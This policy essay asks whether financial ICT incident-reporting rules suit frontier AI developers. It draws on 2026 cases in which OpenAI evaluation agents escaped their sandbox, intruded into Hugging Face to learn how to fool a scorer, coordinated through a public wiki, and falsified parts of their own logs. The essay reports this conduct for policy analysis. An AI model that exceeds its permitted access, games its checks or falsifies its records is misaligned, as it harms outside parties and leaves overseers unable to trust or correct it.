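# What mandatory ICT incident reporting in finance teaches about reporting frontier AI safety incidents

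## The reporting rules and the argument for copying them

Incident reporting laws require a firm to tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong in its operations. Aviation, car manufacturing and public health have had such laws for decades. In finance, they also cover information and communication technology (ICT), the computer systems, networks and data that a firm runs on. A bank must notify its supervisor within hours or, at most, days if its payment system fails for a day or a criminal group obtains its customer files. In 2024 the European Union enacted a similar duty for the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and US states, beginning with California, have followed since 2025. The financial rules have been in use longer, so people who draft or apply the AI rules can ask how much of them to copy.

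### What the reports are for

The most obvious purpose of the reporting rules is early warning. Trouble at one bank can spread to others because banks share software suppliers, settle payments through one another and depend on depositors who may withdraw their money on a rumour. The preamble to the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022) describes how a local incident at any of about 22,000 financial firms could spread through the whole system and set off liquidity runs, in which customers and trading partners pull out cash faster than a firm can raise it. An authority that learns of an attack on one bank may be able to warn others before the attackers reach them.

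The same report also helps an authority supervise the firm that sent it. A bank's supervisor needs to know whether the bank can keep operating, whether its controls were adequate and whether it needs outside help. The authorities that wind up failing banks may also need this information, so the EU legislators listed them, along with law enforcement, among the bodies that should exchange incident information.

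Learning across firms takes longer. Several hundred outages described in the same terms may show that many firms depend on the same fragile piece of software, which would be hard to tell from one outage. For this purpose, a report sent weeks later, once the firm has established the cause, is more useful than a hurried call on the first day.

American bank regulators gave all three reasons when they wrote their own rule. Until then, as the FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) explained, no general federal requirement obliged banks to give their regulators prompt notice of a serious computer incident. Regulators did hear of some incidents through other channels, such as reports under the Bank Secrecy Act and guidance on stolen customer data. A hardware fault that locks customers out of their accounts may involve neither a crime nor a theft, and so could slip past both. In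 the preamble to the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), the agencies listed five uses for prompt notice:

- noticing emerging threats to banks and the wider system early
- judging the danger to the affected bank and acting on it
- arranging help through the Treasury's cybersecurity office
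- giving banks information and guidance
- comparing incidents across banks, so as to adjust guidance and supervision

These purposes conflict because a warning has to go out before anyone understands the incident, and a useful lesson can only be drawn afterwards. The European Union presented staged reporting as the compromise in recital 101 of NIS2, its general cybersecurity law, in which a short early notice limits the incident's spread and lets the firm ask for help, and fuller reports follow as the facts become known.

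Reporting also takes time from the people who understand the failure while they are busy repairing it. The American agencies received 35 comments on their draft. Most supported it, but four opposed it as burdensome or duplicative and warned that it could get in the way of the response. EU legislators shared this worry and wrote in the preamble of NIS2 that governments should make sure reporting does not draw staff away from handling the incident.

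### DORA, NIS2 and the US bank notification rule

The most detailed of the three regimes is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA. After the 2008 financial crisis, lawmakers concentrated on strengthening banks' finances and paid less attention to their ICT, so the rules on ICT developed unevenly from country to country. A group with a banking licence in one member state and a payments licence in another could face different definitions of a reportable incident and have to report to different authorities. In April 2019 the three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate national supervisors of banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly advised the EU to write a single set of requirements for the sector. The Commission proposed DORA in 2020. According to European Sources Online, the negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 10 May 2022, and the law appeared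 in the Official Journal on 27 December.

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025. As an EU regulation, it binds firms directly in every member state without any national act. Its list of "financial entities" has twenty entries, including banks, insurers, stock exchanges, crypto-asset companies, credit rating agencies and crowdfunding platforms. Some small entities are exempt, such as pension institutions whose schemes have no more than 15 members in total. EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* summarises the aim as ensuring that these firms can withstand, respond to and recover from ICT disruption. Besides incident reporting, DORA requires firms to test their systems, manage their ICT risks and control their contracts with outside suppliers, so the authority that receives an incident report already has other ways of learning about the firm that sent it.

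NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, dates from the same day as DORA but, unlike DORA, is a directive, so member states must pass their own laws and a firm's duties come from those laws. The International Trade Administration's *EU Cybersecurity NIS2 Directive to be transposed National Law by October 2024* gives 17 October 2024 as the deadline for passing them and the following day as the date they were to take effect. Where a government legislated late, firms' duties therefore began later. Under the earlier directive of 2016, national governments had to identify which essential operators to cover, and in finance they included only some banks, trading venues and central counterparties (which stand between buyer and seller in a trade). NIS2 mostly uses size instead. The compliance guide *NIS2 Directive* gives the threshold as 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, across 18 sectors, with some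 smaller providers of internet infrastructure also covered.

For financial firms, DORA takes precedence over NIS2 on incident reporting. NIS2 is still a useful comparison because it shows how EU lawmakers applied much the same idea to hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers, which have far less in common with one another than banks do. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke marked up the proposed changes in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2025) and *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2025).

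The US bank notification rule is older and much narrower. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which share the supervision of American banks, issued it jointly in November 2021. It took effect on 1 April 2022, and banks had until 1 May to comply. It applies to the national and state banks under the agencies' supervision, savings associations, bank holding companies and the US operations of foreign banks, but not to certain clearing and payment utilities that other federal rules already cover. Bank service providers, the outside companies that run systems for banks, have a separate duty to notify their bank customers rather than the government. The bank must then decide whether the provider's problem amounts to an incident of its own.

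The rule is a codified regulation and was still legally binding in July 2026. By then banks were asking regulators for some reciprocity. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, reported that the regulators had promised, in an unenforceable memo, to tell banks about breaches of the regulators' own systems, with a longer deadline than the one banks face. Incident reports are sensitive because they can describe a bank's weaknesses, and the bank has no control over how well the recipient protects them.

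### What a frontier AI model is, and why its developer reports

The AI duties apply to a product with no close equivalent in banking law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can support many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. One such model may underlie a customer service chatbot, a programming tool and a system for summarising medical notes, each sold by a different company.

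Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers mostly use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers whose models reach 10²⁵ operations, and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them, can also designate models below that threshold. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and so knows early which rules will apply. But it is only a proxy for capability, and a small, cheaply trained model may turn out to be dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers keep the power to change both the threshold and the measure.

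Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders can only estimate which models cross the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put existing models well below 10²⁶ operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to count three models above 10²⁶ as of May 2026 and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The CSIS count is more plausible because it at least names the models.

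One reason to put the duty on the developer, even though the harm will often happen at a business that uses the model, is that a defect in the model can reappear in every application built on it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the problem can reach further, because a technique that defeats one model's safeguards often works on other developers' models. A hospital that notices its own assistant misbehaving cannot see how the other applications behave, and it cannot retrain the model as the developer can. The developer also knows how it trained the model, which tests the model failed and how its own staff use unreleased versions. Finally, there are very few such developers, so they are cheap to supervise. Bommasani and colleagues compare drawing this kind of line to US banking law, which applies heightened scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

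A drawback of this arrangement is that developers often know or disclose little about what happens to a model once other companies have built on it. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of developers' transparency in which the average score for information on downstream impact was 15%. They therefore recommend mandatory reports from developers together with voluntary reports from users. Finance does almost the opposite, in that the firm that *uses* the technology to serve customers reports to the authority, even when a supplier is at fault.

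### The duties on AI developers

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" must tell the AI Office about any serious incident. The article leaves the practical detail to the voluntary Code of Practice, which signatories can use to show that they comply. Providers that don't sign must still report incidents and show compliance some other way. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office had no power to enforce it until 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and dates its first formal requests to 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models.

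In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53 that would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power, and asked a group of scholars for advice. The resulting California report recommended a reporting system for harmful events, among other measures. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the usual date for a California statute signed the previous autumn, although CSIS gives January 2027.

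SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services, and the state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. According to Brookings, every developer of a frontier model must report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a full safety framework.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the state legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Negotiators brought the final text close to California's, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives oversight to a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, so a financial regulator will receive the AI reports. Illinois had approved its own bill, S.B. 315, by June 2026. CSIS notes that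 it goes further than the other two by requiring outside evaluation of models. California's is the only one of the three state duties that clearly applied to developers during 2026.

| Regime | Who must report | Recipient | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Twenty kinds of financial firm | National financial supervisor | 17 January 2025 |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and larger organisations in 18 sectors | National incident response team or competent authority | Through national laws, due to apply from 18 October 2024 |
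| US bank notification rule | Banks and bank holding companies; service providers notify their bank customers | The bank's primary federal regulator | 1 April 2022, with compliance from 1 May 2022 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | California Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
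| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Signed December 2025; starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Frontier developers | State authorities | Approved by June 2026 |

The state laws also face a political risk that the bank rules do not. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would override them. CSIS nonetheless sees the state laws as a possible model for such a federal law. If they become one, California's choices about incident reports could carry over into federal law even if its own statute is overridden.

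Supporters of these laws value the reports partly as evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may lock in rules that do not work if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing information that later rules can be based on. Bommasani and colleagues add that a reporting system can reveal kinds of harm that no regulator had thought to look for. Bank supervisors also learn from reports, but they start with a fairly good idea of how a bank fails.

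### The argument for copying finance

The argument for copying the rules starts from the similarity between AI developers and banks. Both are private firms that run complex computer systems and know things about them that no authority knows, and a failure at either can hurt people who never dealt with the firm. Finance already has a method for getting information about such failures to someone who can use it, so on this argument lawmakers should apply the same method to AI.

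As an analogy this is attractive and hard to test. It becomes easier to test if one asks what has to be true of an industry for the method to work there. At a minimum, it seems, the following:

1. Lawmakers can describe the reportable event in advance.
2. The firm can measure the severity of the event soon after it happens.
3. The firm notices the event promptly.
4. The law can name a responsible reporter and a competent recipient.
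5. The recipient can act on the report.
6. Firms have reason to report truthfully.

If all six premises hold for frontier AI, rules modelled on the financial ones should work there, perhaps with adjusted numbers. If one fails, the conclusion still partly holds, but some part of the rules will need to be replaced. The premises also depend on each other. For example, a firm cannot measure the severity of an event that nobody has defined, and a capable recipient can do little with reports that leave out what matters.

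Most of these premises correspond to something Bommasani and colleagues say the designer of a reporting system must decide or could get wrong. They consider defining a reportable incident the main difficulty. This looks manageable in banking because everybody knows that a bank is supposed to take deposits, make payments and keep records, and an incident is roughly an interruption or corruption of those functions. The capabilities and risks of frontier models are uncertain, so a definition has to be broad enough to cover surprises but not so broad that the authority receives too many trivial reports. Bommasani and colleagues would begin with a narrow set of harms and widen it later.

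A bank can measure an incident's severity by counting the customers locked out and the hours its systems were down. It is less clear what an AI developer should count when a model has done something alarming but nobody has yet been harmed, or when the harm is help the model gave to someone whose plans are unknown.

A reporting duty works only for events that the firm detects, and Bommasani and colleagues likewise say that firms must have the means to monitor for whatever they have to report. When card payments stop, customers complain within minutes. But an AI developer may not notice when its model causes harm inside a customer's private system, or acts against instructions during an internal test that no human is watching.

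It is also already clear in banking who reports and to whom, because each bank has a licence and a supervisor that knew it before the incident. An AI product may involve a developer, a company that hosts the model, another that builds an application on it, and a user, any of whom might have some of the relevant information. Reports under the AI laws go to bodies as different as a specialist office in Brussels and a state emergency service.

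Whether the recipient can act on a report depends partly on its money and staff. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably far larger. Acting on a report also depends on the recipient's powers and knowledge. A bank examiner, for example, can require changes at a bank and usually knows which changes to ask for.

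The premise about truthfulness may be the hardest to check, because a missing report leaves little trace. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting adverse reactions to vaccines is mandatory. They think reporting systems work best where firms and regulators both want to find the risk, or where the law protects those who report it. NASA, for example, collects confidential aviation safety reports on behalf of the federal regulator. An AI developer that reports candidly may expect help from the authority, but it may also expect a lawsuit and bad press.

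All six premises depend on the assumption that the rules achieve their purposes in finance. This assumption also needs evidence, because DORA has applied for less than two years and the US rule for less than five. The next sections describe the AI incidents of 2026 that can serve as test cases, then test the premises in the order given here.

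## AI incidents of 2026 and who was told

In 2026 several AI developers had to account for models that had entered other organisations' computer systems, or written to their websites, without permission. The models were running as agents, using software that let them run code or open web pages without a person approving each step. In the best documented cases, the agents were in training or in evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, so there were no customers using them who could have reported a problem. Outsiders were the first to publish three of the five cases below.

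### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, announced that the company had detected an intruder in part of its production systems earlier that week. An autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had noticed the attack with the help of AI tools that sort security alerts, but did not know which model the attacker had used. The company said it had already reported the incident to law enforcement, though it did not name the agency. It was still working out whether the intruder had touched any customer's data.

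The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's own software. The company had been running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without some of the safeguards its public products have. Agents in the evaluation gained internet access that they should not have had and broke into Hugging Face to look for material about the test. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's customers did not lose any data or service.

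Even the date of this event depends on where one starts counting. In a later technical timeline, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, the first of them on 9 July, although the intruder spent only about two and a half days inside its systems. OpenAI begins its account of the intrusion on 8 July, when agents in the evaluation first reached the internet. But it also lists a series of earlier signs:

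- On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. The agents should have been working separately, and such notes grew into a message board.
- In late May agents obtained internet access without permission. An internal team observed this at about the time it happened, and saw an agent using the message board.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
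- On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal software service. Staff found the next day that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it and took it offline. OpenAI told the software's maker, JFrog, about the underlying flaw on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

The leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the technical report, that some of these signs should have triggered an earlier response. It also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but was not running it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The date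 of detection could therefore be in May, in June, on 5 July or on 19 July, depending on how much a firm has to understand about a problem to have detected it. Rules that set a reporting deadline from detection need to specify how much understanding is required.

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own research network. This activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and staff saw no connection at first. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The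 two companies realised only then that they were probably investigating the same event.

OpenAI learned of its part in the intrusion a week after it ended, and somewhat by luck, since the alert that led to the discovery was about something else. If the agents had left OpenAI's own network alone, Hugging Face might have had to find the link to OpenAI.

### What OpenAI told the public and the authorities

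OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, the day after it found the link. Its announcement described a "security incident during model evaluation" and, further down, an "unprecedented cyber incident". By 26 August it was calling the event a "warning shot" and describing it largely as misalignment, meaning that the models had acted against their developer's aims. The two descriptions suggest different remedies. A security incident calls for stronger security, but misalignment is a fault in the model that may recur wherever the model runs.

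OpenAI's first announcement was quick but needed many corrections. It credited the company's security team with discovering the activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July but left out how late and indirect the discovery was. It also described the second model as "pre-release". On 28 July OpenAI explained that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. In the same update, it said that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few accounts in other evaluations, and that it was notifying the owners of those services. It said it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion. The drafters of staged reporting rules would expect roughly this of an early notice, though here OpenAI chose its own stages.

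OpenAI also informed the EU's AI Office, though the date is unknown. Both Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) confirm the notice. The duty to report already applied in July, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it.

It is less clear what OpenAI told the American authorities. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether the company had told federal authorities about the matter, and the FBI declined to comment. The White House's cyber office and OpenAI had not answered similar questions when the newspaper published its story on 23 July. Members of Congress later demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety bill, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU.

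California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, has its own reporting law, SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under that law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The research group LawAI is less certain and finds it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the existing reporting laws. The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation anyway. The confirmed notices are one from OpenAI to a public authority, in Brussels, and one from the victim to law enforcement.

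### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what its agents had done. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff, and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research joined them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days the three spent working at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They could not read all of this in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

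OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated through the board and that about 700 of these took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had first written, on 21 July, that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and were looking for a general way to fool the scorer into passing them.

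The investigators also found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of what it did. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but it means that an AI developer may not be able to assume, as a bank reconstructing an outage normally can, that its logs are either intact or missing.

The terms of the investigation limit what one can conclude from it. OpenAI set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own network. The company's internal investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, although the investigators state that, apart from the cases they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's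 models. They also admit that concern that a serious investigation might deter developers from inviting the next one affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

The investigation therefore provides good evidence of how the agents behaved, but almost none of how OpenAI did. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, made the same complaint to Mission Local, saying it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. The public has mostly OpenAI's own account of this.

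### The German wiki

OpenAI had described only the Hugging Face incident in detail, but its agents had also spent weeks on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison, summarizing the researchers' timeline, dates the agents' first test edits, on a different wiki, to 11 May and their first posts on DseWiki to 24 May.

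The agents used the wiki as a message board to exchange test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. SiliconANGLE reports about 17,000 posts, and Fortune reports that the activity lasted roughly two months.

The site's moderator, the first person known to have reacted, began deleting pages in June. The agents responded by creating backups. Reuters journalists Seetharaman and Satter published the story on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI officials had learned of the activity weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face.

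Researchers led by the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale had independently found the wiki in late August while searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents. They linked the activity to OpenAI partly through the agents' user names, about half of which suggested a connection with the company, and partly through server logs. They also noticed that OpenAI employees kept visiting the site after the episode. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it now called the "wiki incident".

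OpenAI's spokesperson had told Seetharaman and Satter that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The spokesperson also said the company had acted in good faith and had disclosed relevant incidents. The claimed lack of connection is a weak reason for silence. The technical report of 26 August covers several events, including some from May, that by OpenAI's own account had no known connection with the attack. The company could also have published a short, separate notice.

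Other parts of the story are disputed. Four people told Reuters that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more widely at such activity but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, considered the agents' efforts to tamper with the website a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed. This second disagreement affects whether the case looks like an attack on a third party or a large amount of unwanted text on a neglected website.

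According to Euractiv, OpenAI did not report the wiki case to the AI Office. It does not seem to have told the people who run the site either. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters later in September that the company had not contacted him. He preferred not to say whether he had contacted any authority. The wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

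By then researchers had found at least ten more sites that the agents had used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers still finding new ones on 10 September. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's public statements in August would not have known about any of these sites.

### The RubyGems incident

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download code packages. On 11 September, independent security researchers reported publicly that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May, partly by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit anything. It is unknown when OpenAI first learned of the activity.

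A week later, a European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report. The Commission had already warned developers that month to take such reports seriously. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, since the one case it reported, Hugging Face, seems to be the most serious of those known. That is plausible, though three cases are little evidence of a policy. OpenAI may also have had little to report, if its account of the incident is right.

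The RubyGems incident is a harder test for a reporting rule than the Hugging Face incident, because the researchers and OpenAI still disagree about what the agents did. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim had its own logs, and both companies soon agreed on the main facts. An authority that waited for similar agreement about RubyGems might wait a long time.

On 5 September, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models. On 16 September, it announced one, meant to speed up internal reporting, and disclosed further cases of misalignment.

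### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Other developers had such incidents too. In the summer of 2026, one of Anthropic's recent models gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* places that disclosure and a similar one from Meta within days of the Hugging Face case. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement may have prompted other developers to check their records or to publish what they had already found, but it doesn't show which.

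According to Mission Local, the incidents at Anthropic and Meta involved the outside organisations' production systems, those in daily use, and SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. The AI Office later sent Anthropic and OpenAI requests for information because it had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. It is not known whether Anthropic had also filed a serious incident report.

The remaining case happened in July at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. During testing, agents acted against real people and organisations. The AI laws put their duties on developers, so it is not obvious who would have to report an incident that begins at a government tester.

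The table sets out the dates. An "unknown" does not mean that anyone withheld the information.

| Incident | Date of event | Detection | Disclosure to the public | Report to an authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 8–13 July 2026, with earlier signs from May | Hugging Face: in the week of 13 July. OpenAI: alert on 19 July, link found on 20 July | Hugging Face: 16 July. OpenAI: 21 July | Hugging Face to law enforcement, by 16 July. OpenAI to the AI Office, date unknown |
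| OpenAI agents on DseWiki | From 24 May 2026, for six weeks to two months | Moderator: by June. OpenAI: some weeks before 4 September. Researchers: late August | Researchers and Reuters: 4 September. OpenAI: 5 September | None to the AI Office. Others unknown |
| OpenAI agents and RubyGems | May 2026 | OpenAI: unknown. Researchers: by 11 September | Researchers: 11 September | No formal report to the AI Office as of 18 September |
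| Anthropic model and three organisations | Summer 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic: within days of the Hugging Face case | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

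## What kind of event has to be reported

Lawmakers have to define which events must be reported before anyone knows what the next event will look like. The financial rules describe damage to computer systems, while the AI laws mostly describe harm to people and property. In the incidents of 2026, models got into computer systems or around their developers' controls, but nobody is known to have been injured. Events of roughly this kind are covered by the descriptions in the financial rules but mostly not by those in the AI laws.

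### Damage to systems, whatever the cause

DORA's basic term is the "ICT-related incident". Under Article 3(8), this is something the financial firm did not plan, whether one event or several connected ones, that compromises the security of its network and information systems. The incident must also harm the firm's services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. Data are available when the people who need them can get them, and confidential when nobody else can. They have integrity when nobody has improperly altered or destroyed them, and they are authentic when they come from their apparent source.

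NIS2 uses the same four properties. Article 6(6) defines an "incident" as an event that compromises any of them in the data a system stores, sends or processes, or in the services people access through it. Article 6(5) separately defines a "near miss" as an event that could have compromised them but was prevented or did not materialise.

The US bank notification rule defines a "computer-security incident" more narrowly. An event counts only if it "results in actual harm" to a computer system or the data it holds, by damaging their confidentiality, integrity or availability. The banking agencies' draft also included potential harm and violations of a bank's security policies, but they dropped both from the final rule. An attack that a bank's defences stop completely therefore does not count.

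None of these definitions requires an attacker. A faulty software update that locks customers out of their accounts compromises availability just as ransomware does, and the American agencies listed a failed system upgrade among their examples. DORA also has a category for banks and payment firms, the payment-related incident, which need not involve ICT. Definitions that don't depend on the cause would be useful for AI too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody had told them to, but it was not quite an equipment failure either. Under such a definition, OpenAI could send its first notice without deciding whether the event was an attack or an accident.

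Firms have to report only incidents that are major (DORA), significant (NIS2) or notification incidents (the US rule). Under NIS2 and the US rule, the damage to the system must be real, but its consequences need not have happened yet. A significant incident may be one that is "capable of causing" severe disruption, and a notification incident one that is "reasonably likely" to disrupt a bank materially. Lawmakers worry more about what might follow from the damage, such as customers losing money or panicking, so a bank must report without waiting for those harms to occur.

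The financial definitions would carry over less easily in one respect, because they concern the reporting firm's own systems and services. Banks are usually the victims of the incidents they report, whereas an AI developer may have to report harm that its product did to someone else. The July intrusion was a clear loss of confidentiality for Hugging Face, but it did not happen on OpenAI's computers. A definition copied from DORA would have covered the 4 July outage of an internal software service, which the agents caused, and the later compromise of OpenAI's research network. It would not clearly have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which was the incident that made the news.

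### Harm to people and property

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", in Article 3(49), has two parts. There must be an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and this must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains in a commentary on the European Commission's guidance:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
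- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Commission's draft guidance covers a different duty, which Article 73 places on suppliers of high-risk AI systems, but both duties use this definition. The draft interprets "malfunction" broadly. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, it can include misclassifications, a significant drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour. The draft is much stricter about outcomes. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that an infringement of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes with them significantly and on a large scale, as a discriminatory recruitment tool might. Almost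 any odd behaviour can therefore count as a malfunction, but very little of it will lead to an outcome serious enough to be reported.

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. In the text of the statute kept by the legal database Counsel Stack, they are:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them out without permission, where this results in death or bodily injury (the weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what the model does)
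- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or use of it, will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight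 in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. The statute excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from other software to which the model made no material contribution.

It makes sense to ask what the act would be if a human had done it, because this avoids the question of what a model intends. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that the attacker accessed a computer intentionally. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that this leaves no clear culprit when an AI system acts by itself. But SB 53 uses the human comparison only within its definition of a catastrophe, so a small theft by a model isn't reportable on that ground.

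The whistleblower provisions that California enacted with SB 53 define the same term slightly more broadly. As reproduced by FindLaw, they refer to foundation models generally rather than frontier models, and they include unauthorised access to weights that leads only to damage to or loss of property. The provisions protect employees who assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. An employee might therefore be protected for working on a kind of event that the employer need not report.

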